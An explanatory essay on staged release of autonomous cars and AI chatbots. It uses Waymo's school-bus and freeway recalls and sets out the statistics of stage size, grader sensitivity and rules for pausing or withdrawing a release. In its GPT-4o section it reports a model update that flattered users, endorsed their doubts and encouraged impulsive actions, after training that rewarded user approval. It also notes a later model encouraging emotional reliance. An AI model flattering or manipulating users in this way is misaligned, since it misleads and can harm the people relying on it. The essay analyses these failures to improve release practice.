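Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover the required distance. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

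Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even at two million miles a week, the rate NHTSA gave in October 2025, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's total doesn't show whether there were any deaths, so the mileage alone doesn't complete the test. But the company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Its figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58, which is strong evidence about serious crashes in general.

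It is much weaker evidence about particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a flaw that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. A car would slow down or stop for the bus, then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off while the bus's lights were still flashing. The filing lists 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them have the defect.

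The flaw first appeared after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and detected the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo released the repair to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations by then, though none had hit anyone while passing a bus.

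The fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles when this release went out, but almost none of those miles were evidence about the new software. The older software didn't show the fault, so an assessor who added the old miles to the new ones would have been combining data from two different systems.

Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring how thoroughly a stage tests the cars. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the repair, and received one citation per 1.3 million miles. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, those 16 million miles would contain 1,600 meetings, and the citations alone would put the failure rate at 1 in 130. A stage run in July would have contained very few meetings, however many miles the cars drove, because most schools were closed. Waymo's crash statistics wouldn't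 have revealed the problem either, because passing a stopped school bus without hitting anything isn't a crash.

The repair didn't end the incidents. The Austin school district reported five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The danger to the children was the same as in a software failure, but the immediate cause was a person's mistake, which no repair to the software's predictions would have prevented.

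In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after every affected car had been repaired. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

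Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how unevenly failures can occur. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dates the 13 incidents behind the June recall: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and, after almost a month without any, seven on 18 May. They probably clustered because several cars met the same closure. The earlier formulas treat failures as independent, so they would greatly overstate how soon such a flaw is likely to appear.

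Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April cases, allowed it again once it had measures in place, and restricted it again in May. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June with repaired software. By November, its cars had again entered closed lanes, and Waymo had no remedy ready when it stopped driving on US freeways, The Straits Times reported. A few weeks without incident after a repair are weak evidence unless the cars have encountered the relevant situation many times.

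### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can also fail because the developer measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The offline tests, which ran before any user saw the model, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, and it did well when their reactions were compared with those of users on the old version. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the offline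 tests and user trial had gone well, despite the testers' unease.

A bigger trial would probably have made the decision worse. The trial measured signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and flattery can earn approval. If users prefer the flawed answers, each extra user adds evidence in favour of the flaw. The grader sensitivity for sycophancy was close to zero, so the calculations about stage sizes did not apply. Treating approval as a measure of quality may also have helped cause the problem, since the update's training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have combined to produce the sycophancy.

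The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

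Afterwards, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch despite good trial numbers. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. Because these volunteers may not resemble other users, such a trial is better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

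A developer with the right grader can learn a lot from a short stage. OpenAI's replay of past conversations failed to predict that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance much more often than GPT-5.2. But a stage of 200,000 replies would contain about 64 cases, compared with 25 at GPT-5.2's rate, a difference far too large to be chance.

### Harms that a short stage won't reveal

Some harms appear only after prolonged use. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Suppose a model makes some users dependent on it after a month of daily conversations. A two-day release stage won't reveal any cases, whether it has 1,000 users or 10 million, because nobody in it has used the model for a month. Daniels and Tudor made the same argument about short test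 runs, where testing more copies can't make up for the missing time.

The developer's best option is to give early users the model a month ahead of everyone else and check how they are doing before releasing it more widely. But companies often replace their models quickly and may be unwilling to wait. A developer that doesn't wait has to keep monitoring users after the full release and accept that everyone will be exposed to any flaws at about the same time.

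A short stage also handles too few queries to reveal rare harms. A flaw that shows up on 1 query in 10 million has a 2% chance of appearing during a two-day stage at 1% of traffic.

Unreported failures are probably the most common problem, because a user who gets a confident wrong answer often has no reason to complain. If people or automatic monitors notice a share s of failures, s × p replaces p, as it did for graders.

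| Share of failures noticed | Chance that the two-day stage reveals the flaw | Time needed at 1% of traffic for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 1.5 days |
| 50% | 86% | 3 days |
| 10% | 33% | 15 days |
| 1% | 4% | 150 days |

Waiting for complaints is therefore a poor plan. The developer can have a grader of known sensitivity read all the answers from a stage, or a random sample of them. It can also use records kept by others. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district's reports provide much of what regulators know about the problem. Few chatbot users have comparable records, but a hospital could compare the chatbot's doses with those its pharmacists finally dispensed.

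### Release under uncertainty

Developers who wait for conclusive evidence may never release, because much of the evidence comes only from use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that a release can still be responsible if the developer tests as much as is practicable, engineers the car rigorously, commits firmly to learning from operation, and has a safety culture strong enough to make the company act on what it learns. The developer must expect, on the available evidence, that the car will be safe enough. The remaining uncertainty can be larger than traditional safety engineering would allow, as long as feedback from operation will reduce it.

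They imagine a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data, used it to run 10 billion simulated miles, and checked the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are 1,000 different kinds of such events, about 370 of them will be absent from the data, and one of those 370 will happen about every 270,000 miles. The simulations won't help much if they are built only from events in the data.

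Koopman and Wagner therefore want developers to investigate near misses, as the aviation industry does, instead of waiting for crashes. If a dangerous situation ends in a near miss 99 times out of 100, the developer will probably learn about it long before anyone is hurt. Passing a school bus without a collision is one such near miss. For the medical chatbot, a near miss might be a wrong dose that a nurse notices and corrects.

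A company could use this argument to justify releasing a poor product. Koopman and Wagner explicitly say that a developer may not set low goals at the start on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. That condition is hard to enforce from outside, since "practicable" testing depends partly on how much the company wants to spend, and a safety culture is harder to audit than a test result. The argument also depends on near misses having the same causes as accidents, and on the damage from an early failure being tolerable. I think it is persuasive for a chatbot that occasionally gives a wrong answer to a professional who checks it, but much less so when the first failure could be catastrophic.

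### When to widen, pause and withdraw

A developer should write the rules before the first stage, when nobody has a result to defend yet. The number of failures that stops a release is a compromise between the risk of stopping an acceptable model and the risk of continuing with an unacceptable one. Suppose the developer would tolerate a failure on 1 query in a million, which is ten a day at full traffic, but not on 1 in 50,000. In a stage of 200,000 queries where somebody notices every failure, the possible rules compare as follows.

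| Stop the release at | Chance of stopping an acceptable model | Chance of stopping the flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| The first failure | 18% | 98% |
| The second failure | 1.8% | 91% |
| The third failure | 0.1% | 76% |

It makes sense to pause a release at the first failure and withdraw the model at the second. A pause does little harm and gives the developer time to find out whether the failure comes from the weights or from one group of servers. If the failure could kill someone, a single failure is enough reason to withdraw the model.

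Some other rules follow from the cases above:

- Widen only after the stage has included the situations that matter, such as weekdays, school terms and long conversations, and count how often each one came up.
- Keep each stage within the limit set by the clean record, and shrink that record if the early users are untypical. If the trigger is a tenth as common among them, 200,000 clean queries count as only 20,000.
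- Pause if a careful tester thinks something is wrong, even if the measurements look good.
- Keep the previous version ready to run, and practise returning to it.
- If the trigger is known and easy to avoid, withdraw the model from that situation first, as Waymo did with freeways.
- After a repair, count clean encounters with the trigger. If the old version failed on 1 encounter in 100, it takes about 300 clean ones to be 95% confident that the new version does better.

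When the developer has a repair that works, it can fix every copy with one change. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because it can't make other people replace their copies.

A repair also changes every copy, so it can introduce a new flaw to all of them. That is a reason to release the repair in stages too, but a slow release leaves some users with the old flaw for longer. If the developer in the running example spread a repair evenly over 12 days, about as long as Waymo took with the school-bus fix, users would encounter about 1,200 more failures before it finished. Returning to the previous version is usually faster and safer, if that version didn't have the flaw. The developer can then release the repaired model in stages, starting again at a small share of traffic.
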